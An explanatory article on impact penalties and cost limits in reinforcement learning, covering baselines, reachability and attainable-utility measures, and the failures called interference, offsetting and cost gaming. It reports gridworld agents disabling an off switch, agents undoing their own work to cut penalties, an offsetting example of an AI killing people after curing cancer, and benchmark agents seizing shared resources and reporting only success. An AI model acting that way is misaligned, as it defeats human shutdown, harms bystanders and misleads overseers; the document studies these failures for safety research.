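# Offsetting, interference and cost gaming in impact penalties and constrained reinforcement learning

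## Two ways to add safety to a reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The designer who writes the score usually covers only the task itself, so the agent can do damage along the way without losing points. Designers have two main remedies. An impact penalty subtracts points in proportion to how far the agent's surroundings have moved from some reference condition. With a cost limit, the designer leaves the score alone, measures harm separately and caps it. Either remedy can give the agent a new incentive to misbehave.

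A Markov decision process can describe a household robot's job of carrying a box from the hall to the kitchen. The state is everything about the house that affects what happens next, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase in the corridor is intact. An action is what the robot does in one time step, such as moving one pace forward. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the robot receives a reward, here 1 when the box arrives and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the job from start to finish. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total reward per episode. Often a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that earlier rewards count for more.

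That reward does not include the vase. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and goes through the vase, while the way round takes twelve. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth about 0.904 and the detour about 0.886, so the best policy breaks the vase for a gain of less than 0.02. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that a designer who rewards one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives every other aspect no value, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the house also has sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody will think of everything that can break.

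On the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. If a robot is making an omelette, breaking a vase on the way to the kitchen is a side effect, but breaking the eggs is not. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a real case in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

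### The impact penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, usefully split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the robot for that task. The designer is more likely to leave things out of the environment part. An impact penalty replaces that part with the crude rule of changing as little as possible.

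The rule depends on the assumption that people have already arranged the house roughly as they like it, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. This is plausible for vases but less so for weather or dust. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be useful if it entirely leaves out what humans want, because some large physical changes matter to no one and some small ones matter a great deal. She still saw a possible advantage in keeping the penalty as a separate term, since people could then inspect that part of the reward by itself.

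In the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave it, the robot receives at each step

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state after the action, s′ is the baseline state, and d is the deviation measure, a formula that turns the difference between the two states into a number. The weight β sets how much task reward one unit of deviation is worth. So the designer has three choices to make: the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight.

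The weight β determines whether the robot spares the vase but still breaks the eggs. Suppose that breaking either scores d = 0.5 and that the penalty applies once. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.05. The robot gains only about 0.02 by going through the vase, so it walks round, but it gets a reward of 1 for a finished omelette, so it still breaks the eggs. With β = 0.01 the penalty is too small to stop it breaking the vase, and with β = 3 the penalty is large enough to stop it making the omelette.

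### Three baselines

Suppose the robot starts work at noon, when there is a sandwich on the kitchen table. It opens the kitchen door at 12:05, a resident eats the sandwich at 12:10, and the robot sets the box down in the kitchen at 12:15. The penalty for setting down the box depends on which state of the house we use for comparison, and each baseline specifies a different one.

| House at a quarter past twelve | Sandwich | Kitchen door | Box |
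|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | eaten | open | on the kitchen floor |
| Starting-state baseline | on the table | shut | in the hall |
| Inaction baseline | eaten | shut | in the hall |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | eaten | open | in the robot's arms |

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent skipped only its last action, so it includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for how well the agent should perform.

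"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. In small simulated worlds, the designer can include an action that has no effect and define the inaction baseline as what happens if the system chooses it at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead used a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the system on. These baselines can differ, because a robot standing still in a corridor is in people's way, which it would not be if it had stayed in its packaging. Stopping halfway through a job is also a poor definition of inaction. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, where suddenly ceasing to act may be far from passive.

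### Deviation measures

Comparing two houses object by object would require the designer to say which objects count. The measures that matter most here compare what the agent could still bring about from each state instead. They build on reachability, written R(x; y), which tells how easily an agent in state x can get to state y:

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

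where N is the number of steps from x to y. If the agent is already there, R is 1. If it can never get there, R is 0. With γ set to 1 the number of steps stops mattering, and R is simply the best available probability of ever arriving.

Unreachability asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act. Once the robot has broken one vase, it can no longer reach the baseline state, so d is 1, and breaking ninety-nine more vases does not increase d.

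Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to deal with this, looks at every state the world could be in. For each one it takes the loss in reachability between the baseline state and the actual state, and then it averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose the house contains a hundred vases that the robot can break but not mend, and let γ be 1. From the intact house, the robot can reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts half of those combinations permanently out of reach, so d = 0.5. Breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, so d = 0.75. Unlike unreachability, the measure therefore registers the second vase. But although it is sensitive to magnitude, it is not proportional to harm, since breaking all hundred vases scores just under 1, less than twice the score for breaking one.

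Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, that is, other jobs the agent might have had. Write Vᵢ(s) for the most reward the agent could collect from state s if its job were the i-th one. Then

d(s; s′) = average over i of |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

If each auxiliary job is "get to state x", with one job for every state, the value of each job becomes the reachability of its state, and the two measures are closely related. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, reports that even auxiliary jobs defined by randomly generated reward functions, which carry no information about what the designer wanted, produced cautious and effective behaviour in small grid worlds. This is probably because an act like breaking a vase closes off many jobs at once, so almost any sample of jobs includes some of them.

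The two formulas also differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, max(…, 0), which counts losses but sets gains to zero. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference, which counts both. Suppose the robot picks up the key to the study, and can now earn more on the auxiliary job "tidy the study" than it could have by standing still. The absolute difference counts the whole gain, while the truncated difference ignores it. One reason to penalise gains is that an agent that gathers keys has more ways to do harm later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still builds on attainable utility, gives a related reason: counting change in both directions helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Krakovna and colleagues note that the choice of difference is independent of the rest of the formula, so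 a designer can also use relative reachability with absolute differences or attainable utility with truncated ones.

### The cost limit

The other remedy needs no baseline. The designer defines a cost signal, a number separate from the task reward that is meant to record harm or rule-breaking, and sets a cost limit L. For the household robot the cost c might be 1 in every step in which it touches something fragile and 0 in every other step. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent must

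maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ L

The sums run over an episode, and E is the expected value. With L = 2, the robot may touch fragile things in up to two steps per episode on average. A designer who wants to limit several kinds of harm can give each its own cost signal and limit, and the agent must then choose a policy that satisfies every limit.

A common way to train such an agent is to put a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and the training procedure works on the expression

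E[Σ r] − λ · (E[Σ c] − L)

Training adjusts the policy to maximize this expression and adjusts λ to minimize it. While the robot is over the limit, the bracket is positive, so λ rises and the penalty for touching things grows. Once the robot is under the limit, λ falls, reaching zero if the robot would stay under the limit without a penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and training raises the fine until the car meets it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer has to fix the fine in advance and hope it is high enough.

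Safety Gym simulates robots moving through clutter and assigns a cost of 1 to each step that contains an unsafe interaction. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared training methods on its eighteen constrained environments. Two methods with a Lagrange multiplier reduced the excess over the cost limit to 2 or 3 per cent of a standard unconstrained method's excess, but earned only a quarter to a third of that method's task reward.

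Separating the objective from safety protects only against harms that the cost signal records. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) therefore claim too much in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* when they write that this separation prevents agents from scoring well at the expense of harmful behaviour. Ray and colleagues respond to critics who say that errors in a cost function can make an agent unsafe just as errors in a reward can, so constraints only move the problem. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a cost for "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next more easily than a reward for assembling widgets. This is a reason to expect better cost signals, but an agent trained with a bad one can still be unsafe.

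A cost signal penalizes only what someone thought to specify, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test worlds, called listing every safety constraint by hand laborious and brittle. An impact penalty, by contrast, applies to nearly every change, including those nobody minds.

### Where the two methods came from

Constrained decision processes are the older of the two approaches. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Routledge describes it as treating a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to neural networks, using a training method that nearly satisfies the limits at every update. Two years later, the paper introducing Safety Gym proposed making constraints the standard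 way to state safety requirements. The goal of this line of work is to keep the agent safe while it is still learning.

Impact penalties grew out of the worry that a misspecified goal remains dangerous however well the agent has learned. In *Concrete Problems* (2016), Amodei and colleagues proposed an "impact regularizer" and suggested in passing that an agent might instead get a limited budget of impact, which is in effect a cost limit. Armstrong and Levinstein, in a manuscript dated 2015, wrote the agent's utility as u − μR, where u represents the goal and R the impact, and wanted u to be bounded so that no gain in u could justify a large impact. Turner and two colleagues added attainable utility in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The two traditions were never entirely separate, since the 2019 paper cites Altman, and Dario Amodei was an author of both *Concrete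 Problems* and the Safety Gym paper.

### Three failures

Interference occurs when an agent blocks changes made by people, other agents or nature because the penalty counts those changes as impact. For example, the robot takes the sandwich away before the resident can eat it. Offsetting occurs when an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions to lower the penalty. This is desirable when the robot shuts the kitchen door behind it, but not when it carries the box back to the hall after collecting its reward. Cost gaming occurs when an agent keeps the measured cost low while leaving the harm in place or moving it elsewhere. For example, a robot penalized for touching vases pushes them off the shelf with a broom.

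In all three cases the agent improves a measure while defeating its purpose. They may therefore be one phenomenon, Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised. Or they may be separate faults that look alike, in which case a designer has no reason to expect that fixing one will reduce the others.

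## Choosing a baseline that does not make the agent block others' changes

An impact penalty gives an agent an incentive to block other people's changes when the baseline leaves those changes out. For example, the starting-state baseline leaves out a person eating a sandwich, so the agent has an incentive to stop them from eating it.

### The Sushi test

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world called Sushi to isolate this incentive. A dish on a conveyor belt moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can walk there without touching the dish or step into the dish's square on the way, which takes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task reward is the same for each.

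The penalty favours taking the dish off the belt. Suppose that the restaurant has as many possible states with the dish uneaten as with it eaten, that the agent could bring about any of them at the start, and that γ is 1. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it is uneaten. The agent has lost half the states it could reach at the start, so relative reachability gives d = 0.5. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still reach all of them, so d = 0. Taking the dish deprives the person of lunch but makes the agent's penalty 0.5β lower in every later step.

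With an inaction baseline, the person also eats the dish in the comparison world. States with an uneaten dish become unreachable there too, so the agent gets no penalty when the person eats and has no reason to prevent it. If the deviation measure counts gains in options as well as losses, the agent is penalized for taking the dish, because it then has options that the baseline world lacks. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to take the dish in the same way, because the belt still carries the dish to the person in that baseline.

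The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its rate of random exploration fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000, after which it always took the action with the highest estimated reward. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that performed best over the final 100 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored performance by what the designer really wanted, which the agent could not see, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the dish.

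With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. The researchers had chosen β in each penalty's favour, so no other weight they tried would have scored higher. Every penalty with either inaction baseline scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, presumably because it had no reason to prefer either route and sometimes took the dish by chance. The starting-state penalty therefore made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. But because the routes are equally long, even a tiny penalty can decide between them, and the test does not show how much task reward an agent would give up to interfere.

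With the unreachability penalty and the starting-state baseline, the agent also left the dish alone, but only because it cannot return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum of 1 and cannot influence the agent's choices, so it would not protect a vase in the restaurant either. In the house, the robot could keep the starting state reachable by hiding the sandwich and putting it back on the table later, so the penalty would again encourage interference.

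The same objection applies to other methods that treat the starting state as the standard. One such method infers people's preferences from how they have arranged their surroundings, and Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent using it to interfere if those surroundings change by themselves. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) rejects the starting-state baseline because it may penalise changes that the agent did not cause, and uses the stepwise inaction baseline instead.

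### The off switch

Switching the agent off is also a change that someone else makes. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in a second grid world, where the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables an off switch. They reported results only for the starting-state and inaction baselines. The table shows these results alongside the Sushi results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

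| Penalty | Dish in Sushi | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | agent takes it | agent leaves it working |
| Inaction baseline, counting losses only | agent leaves it | agent disables it |
| Inaction baseline, counting all changes | agent leaves it | agent leaves it working |

The formulas suggest why the agent disables the switch when the penalty counts only losses. In the inaction baseline, the agent is turned off and can do nothing more. An agent that has disabled the switch can still reach many states, so compared with the baseline it has gained options and lost none. Only a penalty based on the absolute difference penalizes those gains.

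Disabling the switch interferes with a human decision, because the shutdown would have gone ahead if the agent had done nothing. The agent disables the switch to earn the task reward, whereas in Sushi the penalty itself gave it an incentive to take the dish. A penalty on losses alone does not deter the agent from disabling the switch. An inaction baseline stops the penalty from creating an incentive to interfere, but the designer also needs a deviation measure that penalizes interference when the task rewards it.

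Counting all changes can also hinder an agent from making improvements that people want. The result depends on how the designer models shutdown. It did not hold in a similar test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### Paying for other people's reactions

The person in Sushi eats the dish whatever the agent does, but people in a house react to the robot. Suppose the robot moves a vase to a low shelf, and a resident sees it there and decides to smash it. The vase would be intact if the robot had done nothing, so the inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the resident's decision. The robot can avoid such penalties by preventing residents from making decisions.

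Alexander Turner analysed this problem in 2018 and called it clinginess. An agent penalised for every change has a reason to take precautions against other people's actions, and even against small knock-on effects of its own. Turner attributed this partly to modelling people as part of the agent's environment rather than as agents who make their own choices.

Turner's remedy was to work out, turn by turn, which effects the agent is responsible for. For each turn, the agent simulates two futures. In the first it follows its plan through that turn and then stops acting, and in the second it stops one turn earlier. The agent is penalized for an effect that appears only in the first future, provided that the effect also happens under the full plan. Without that condition, a robot that knocks a vase off a table and then catches it would be penalized for a breakage that never occurs. The rule penalizes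 the agent once for each of its own effects and does not penalize it for what people choose to do.

An agent that is not penalized for people's choices has a reason to use people, because it can avoid the penalty for damage by getting someone else to cause it. If a vase is in a robot's way, for example, the robot can leave it where a hurried resident will kick it over. Penalizing the agent for human reactions, however, gives it a reason to restrain people. Turner could see no way, without value judgements, to distinguish a machine forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from a person breaking one for their own reasons after something the machine did. The designer therefore has to choose which incentive to accept.

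The choice may be less stark than that. Stopping people from acting is itself a large departure from the world in which the agent does nothing, so a penalty that includes human reactions might only discourage undue influence. I think this argument works best for a robot that can keep out of people's way, and much less well for one whose task will change what people do no matter how it behaves.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

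*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference. Its method is based on the idea that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent earns an extra reward, on top of the task reward, for staying able to do possible future tasks. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and its value is that state's reachability, which is γᴺ when the state is N steps away. The extra reward is proportional to the average of these values over all the tasks.

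To test for an interference incentive, we set the task reward to zero, so that only the extra reward remains. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and let W(π) be the expected discounted extra reward that a policy π collects from the start. There is an interference incentive if, for some policy π,

W(π) > W(π′)

In other words, an agent with no job to do would still have a reason to depart from doing nothing.

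The basic version of the method fails this test even in a world with two states. In state 0 the dish is uneaten, and in state 1 the person has eaten it. Doing nothing leads from state 0 to state 1 for good, but one action keeps the world in state 0. Write F(0) and F(1) for the probabilities that the future task requires each state. Saving the dish then pays whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the agent lets the person eat only if a future task is at least a hundred times as likely to require the eaten dish as the uneaten one.

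The authors' solution is to add an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy during the current task. When the future task begins, both agents head for its goal, and the real agent collects the reward only once both have arrived. If the real agent is N steps away and the reference agent N′, the task is worth

E[γ^max(N, N′)]

If the person eats the dish by default, the reference agent cannot complete any task that needs the dish. The real agent then gets no reward for such a task, whether or not it saves the dish.

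In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, this provably works. No policy can earn more than γ^N′ on any task, because the larger of N and N′ is never below N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ^N′. Summing over tasks and time steps gives W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every policy π. In this setting the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so the result explains why that penalty passed the Sushi test. The result does not cover the off switch, because the definition leaves out anything the agent does for its current task.

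The 2020 experiments used a version of Sushi in which the interfering route is longer, so the agent must delay its own reward to take the dish. It took the dish in every episode without a reference agent and in none with one. These agents computed the extra reward exactly. When a small neural network estimated it instead, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it, averaged over 50 seeds. The agent using the network also caused more side effects. With or without the reference agent, it broke a vase 0.12 times per episode and pushed a box into a corner 0.22 times, whereas the exact version did neither. Krakovna and colleagues had set β to the highest value that still let the agent do its task. This favours caution but also makes any incentive to interfere as strong as it can be, so it is more convincing that the exact version never interfered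 when it had a reference agent.

The proof fails when the world is random. Suppose a person enters a room and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. We want the agent neither to interfere with the person nor to break the vase. But the method simulates the reference agent separately, so the vase may survive in one world and break in the other. Suppose also that a future task needs the vase, and ignore discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase is intact in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it holds the person back, the vase in its own world is sure to survive and the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has a reason to interfere.

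Random events would have to turn out the same way in both worlds, so that the person stumbles in both or in neither. The probability is then 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes. A programmer can arrange this in a simulator by using the same random seed twice, but nobody knows how to do it for a real room. Krakovna and colleagues list the random case as an open problem and take the baseline policy as given.

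### Removing the incentive to control something

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the agent's reason to control a variable, rather than penalizing the agent for changing it. The method is for parts of the world that the paper calls delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and that deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

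An agent can have an incentive to control a variable when a causal chain runs from its action, through the variable, to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proved a criterion of this kind for causal diagrams. The path-specific method removes this chain from the agent's objective. It scores an action by calculating the reward as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under some default action. The score therefore excludes anything the action gains by changing the variable.

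In the paper's example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. It scores 1 for taking the long way round and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river, and the agent can push them in. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and scores 10. A path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

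A penalty on moving the person could also prevent the push, but with a starting-state baseline it would give the agent a reason to stop the person from walking away. The path-specific agent has no such incentive. If the person leaves the path for some other reason, it takes the short way. However, when Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then went for the ice cream, since nothing in its objective would lead it to pull the person out.

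The method still needs a kind of baseline, because the designer must specify what the delicate variable would do by default. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, write a rule for how the variable normally changes, or assume that it stays as it is. Even the last assumption, though crude, does not give the agent a reason to interfere again, because the agent is not penalized when the real person departs from it. A designer could similarly remove the benefit of disabling the off switch by treating the switch as delicate.

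In return, the designer has to know much more, because they must name each delicate variable and know what affects it. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs, so the designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions.

Removing the incentive does not guarantee safety either. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommendation systems that earn a reward for each click, with users who grow fonder of whatever the systems show them. With the users' preferences treated as delicate, the method slowed the drift in those preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Yet preferences drifted even when the articles were chosen at random. The method protects only things that are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at them.

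### Tests with several agents

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people, a user whom it learns to help and a bystander. Both people keep walking to new goals, and boxes and walls get in their way. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's actions over the next three steps determine the resulting state of the world. They counted a layout as harmful if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random. Between 27 and 96 per cent of layouts were harmful, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

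The highest and lowest rates of harm both came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it harmed the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts. In the rollouts examined, it repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user, perhaps because it treated their movements as noise. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 27 per cent of layouts. Neither assistant had an impact penalty, so the objective of helping the user was enough to cause interference.

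Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss such harm, because a state may remain reachable through other agents' actions even when the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference. Their choice of baseline also affects what counts as harm. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box there. This counts as harm because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander. It would not count as harm against an inaction baseline.

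One alternative is to include other people's interests in the agent's objective. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that an agent consider the future welfare and agency of others, since a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty. Yang and colleagues tried a related objective, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The designer must also decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant needs information about what actions each bystander can take.

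Language-model agents interfere with other people's work too. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource already in use by another task, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent took over the resource and finished its own task while the other task failed. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client, and reported only that the booking had succeeded. Even when agents had explicitly recognised the conflict, they deliberately interfered in 68.5 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful takeovers by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2 per cent.

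## Choosing a baseline that does not make the agent undo its own work

With an inaction baseline, the penalty no longer gives an agent a reason to take a diner's lunch, but it causes another problem when the agent's job is to prevent something. Suppose a robot has to save a vase that is about to fall. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so saving it counts as a deviation, and the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Once the robot has collected its reward, it can end the penalty by breaking the vase.

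### The Vase test

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, an earlier version of their paper on the stepwise measure. They used the conveyor belt from Sushi, with a vase in place of the dish. If the vase reaches the end of the belt, it falls off and breaks. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, which it does by stepping into the vase's square. Every episode lasts 20 steps, and moving does not reduce the reward. A separate score, which the agent cannot see, is 50 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks.

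One of the penalties in the test was a distance: it summed the differences between the current coordinates of the agent and the vase and their coordinates in the baseline state. A distance is the same in both directions, so this measure penalizes preventing a breakage as much as causing one. With the inaction baseline and a low β, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back to break. With β above a certain threshold, it never touched the vase. Both outcomes score 0, and no β in between led the agent to save the vase. The agent behaved much the same when the distance covered only the vase's position.

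### Why a different weight does not help

A constructed example, simpler than the gridworld, shows why. An episode has 20 steps. The agent lifts the vase off the belt in the second step and immediately earns 50. From then on, every step in which the world differs from the inaction baseline costs β·d, where d is always the same size, and there is no discounting. If the agent leaves the vase safe, the difference lasts for the remaining 18 steps. If it puts the vase back, the difference lasts for only 4. The two returns are

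leave the vase safe: 50 − 18βd

put it back: 50 − 4βd

Putting the vase back is better by 14βd for every positive β, so raising β only makes the problem worse. When βd exceeds about 2.8, saving the vase for good earns less than the 0 points for doing nothing. Saving it and then letting it break still earns more than 0 until βd reaches 12.5, and above that the agent leaves the vase on the belt. Both behaviours appeared in the gridworld.

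The result changes if moving costs something. Suppose that putting the vase back takes two extra steps and that each costs m. The agent then puts it back only if

14βd > 2m

or in other words if βd is greater than m/7. With m = 1 and βd = 0.1, leaving the vase safe returns 48.2 and putting it back returns 47.6, so the agent does what the designer wanted.

But a penalty this weak does little to prevent other damage. Suppose the agent could also knock over a second vase on its way, causing a deviation of the same size for 18 steps. With βd at or below m/7, the total penalty for that would be at most 18m/7, or about 2.6m, so the agent would walk no more than two extra steps to avoid it. Longer episodes lower the threshold further. In an episode of 200 steps, βd would have to stay below about m/97 to keep the agent from putting the first vase back.

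The agent has an incentive to undo its work because it earns its reward once, for lifting the vase, while the penalty continues for as long as the vase is whole. Lindner and colleagues explain why this mismatch is common. People usually want a task done for its consequences, but a designer can seldom list them all, so most designers reward only the signal that the task is complete. The consequences then earn no task reward, and an impact penalty makes them a net loss. Changing β changes the size of this loss but does not eliminate it. The household robot has the same incentive to carry the box back to the hall.

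### Which deviation measures leave something to undo

Relative reachability with the inaction baseline did save the vase in the 2018 test. That version ignored how long it takes to reach a state (γ = 1) and counted only losses. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the same group compared more measures on the same task, with these results for the inaction baseline:

| Deviation measure | Penalty while the vase is safe | Agent's behaviour |
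|---|---|---|
| No discounting, losses only | none | leaves the vase safe |
| No discounting, all changes | yes | puts it back |
| Discounting | yes | puts it back |

After saving the vase, the agent could still put it back on the belt and let it break, so it can reach every state it could have reached in the baseline, where the vase is broken. With no discounting, relative reachability and unreachability therefore both give d = 0, and the agent has no penalty to reduce.

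The result is different if the measure counts gains. An agent that has saved the vase can also reach states in which the vase is whole, which are unreachable in the baseline once the vase has broken. If half of all states contain a whole vase, this gain makes d = 0.5 at every step until the agent breaks the vase.

Discounting has a similar effect even when the measure ignores gains, because a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable. Suppose the agent with the saved vase needs four steps to reach the baseline world's current state. With γ = 0.99, the reachability of that state is about 0.96 instead of 1, so the unreachability penalty is about 0.04 per step. This penalty is small for one step, but Krakovna and colleagues had already warned in the first version that it could add up to an incentive to offset if γ was low and episodes were long.

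A designer could therefore avoid offsetting by choosing the measure in the first row, but that measure ignores every change the agent could reverse. A robot could move all the furniture into the garden without penalty as long as it could bring it back in. The measure also does not deter the agent from disabling its off switch. Counting gains would deter this, but with the inaction baseline it also gives the agent a reason to break the vase, so the designer has to choose between the two faults.

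The starting-state baseline does not have this problem, because the vase was whole at the start. Every penalty that used it did well on Vase in the 2018 test. But the agent saves the vase because it keeps things as they were, whether or not anyone wants that, which is also why it stops the diner from getting lunch.

### Telling intended consequences from unintended ones

The idea of offsetting is older than the Vase test. Taylor et al. (2016), in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a system that has to build a house for its operator while keeping its impact low. Living in the house would affect the operator's life, career and spending for years, and these effects would all count as impact, so the system might build the house and then keep the operator out of it.

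Arbital's *Low impact*, an early page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a harsher example. An AI cures cancer, then kills enough people to bring the number of deaths per year back to what it would have been had the AI done nothing. The page calls such steps offsetting actions. It also describes a milder case, in which an AI paints all cars pink and then obscures people's vision so that they do not notice.

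Both sources looked for a way to exempt the consequences that people wanted. Arbital objects that ignoring everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much, because the AI might paint the cars with microscopic machines that keep copying themselves, and their spread also follows from painting the cars. The designer could exempt only the good consequences, but the AI would then need to know which consequences are good. A low-impact rule was appealing because it seemed simpler than teaching an AI human values.

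Yudkowsky's page considers whether the designer could exempt only the typical consequences of a completed task from the penalty, rather than choosing exemptions by value. Almost every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice the colour, and very few lead to self-copying machines, so only the first consequence would be exempt. The page also gives a counterexample, in which an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, even if some release is typical.

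Taylor et al. suggested using a causal model to find the effects that lie downstream of the goal. If the goal is to build a house, the operator's life in it is downstream, but tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials is not. They acknowledged that downstream effects don't exactly match acceptable ones. The house might later collapse because of a bad design, which is downstream but unwanted, while paying for materials is acceptable but not downstream. They therefore also wanted the system to ask its operator about possible effects.

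### Charging for each action once

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which avoids the need to sort consequences by starting afresh from the current state at every step. Once the agent has saved the vase, the saved vase is part of the baseline. Whenever the agent does nothing, the actual state and the baseline are the same, so the penalty is zero.

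In the constructed example, lifting the vase now costs βd once, because skipping that action would have left the vase to break. Leaving it alone afterwards costs nothing. Putting it back would be a second change, which costs another βd if it is of the same size. The returns become

leave the vase safe: 50 − βd

put it back: 50 − 2βd

Leaving the vase safe is better for every positive β, even though the agent loses no reward by moving. The agent does its task as long as βd is below 50, so the designer can also use a much stronger penalty than before.

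Likewise, once the cancer patients have recovered, the default is that they go on living, so killing them would be a new deviation. This works without specifying that recovery is good, because the agent is penalized for the cure only when it provides it and has no continuing penalty to reduce.

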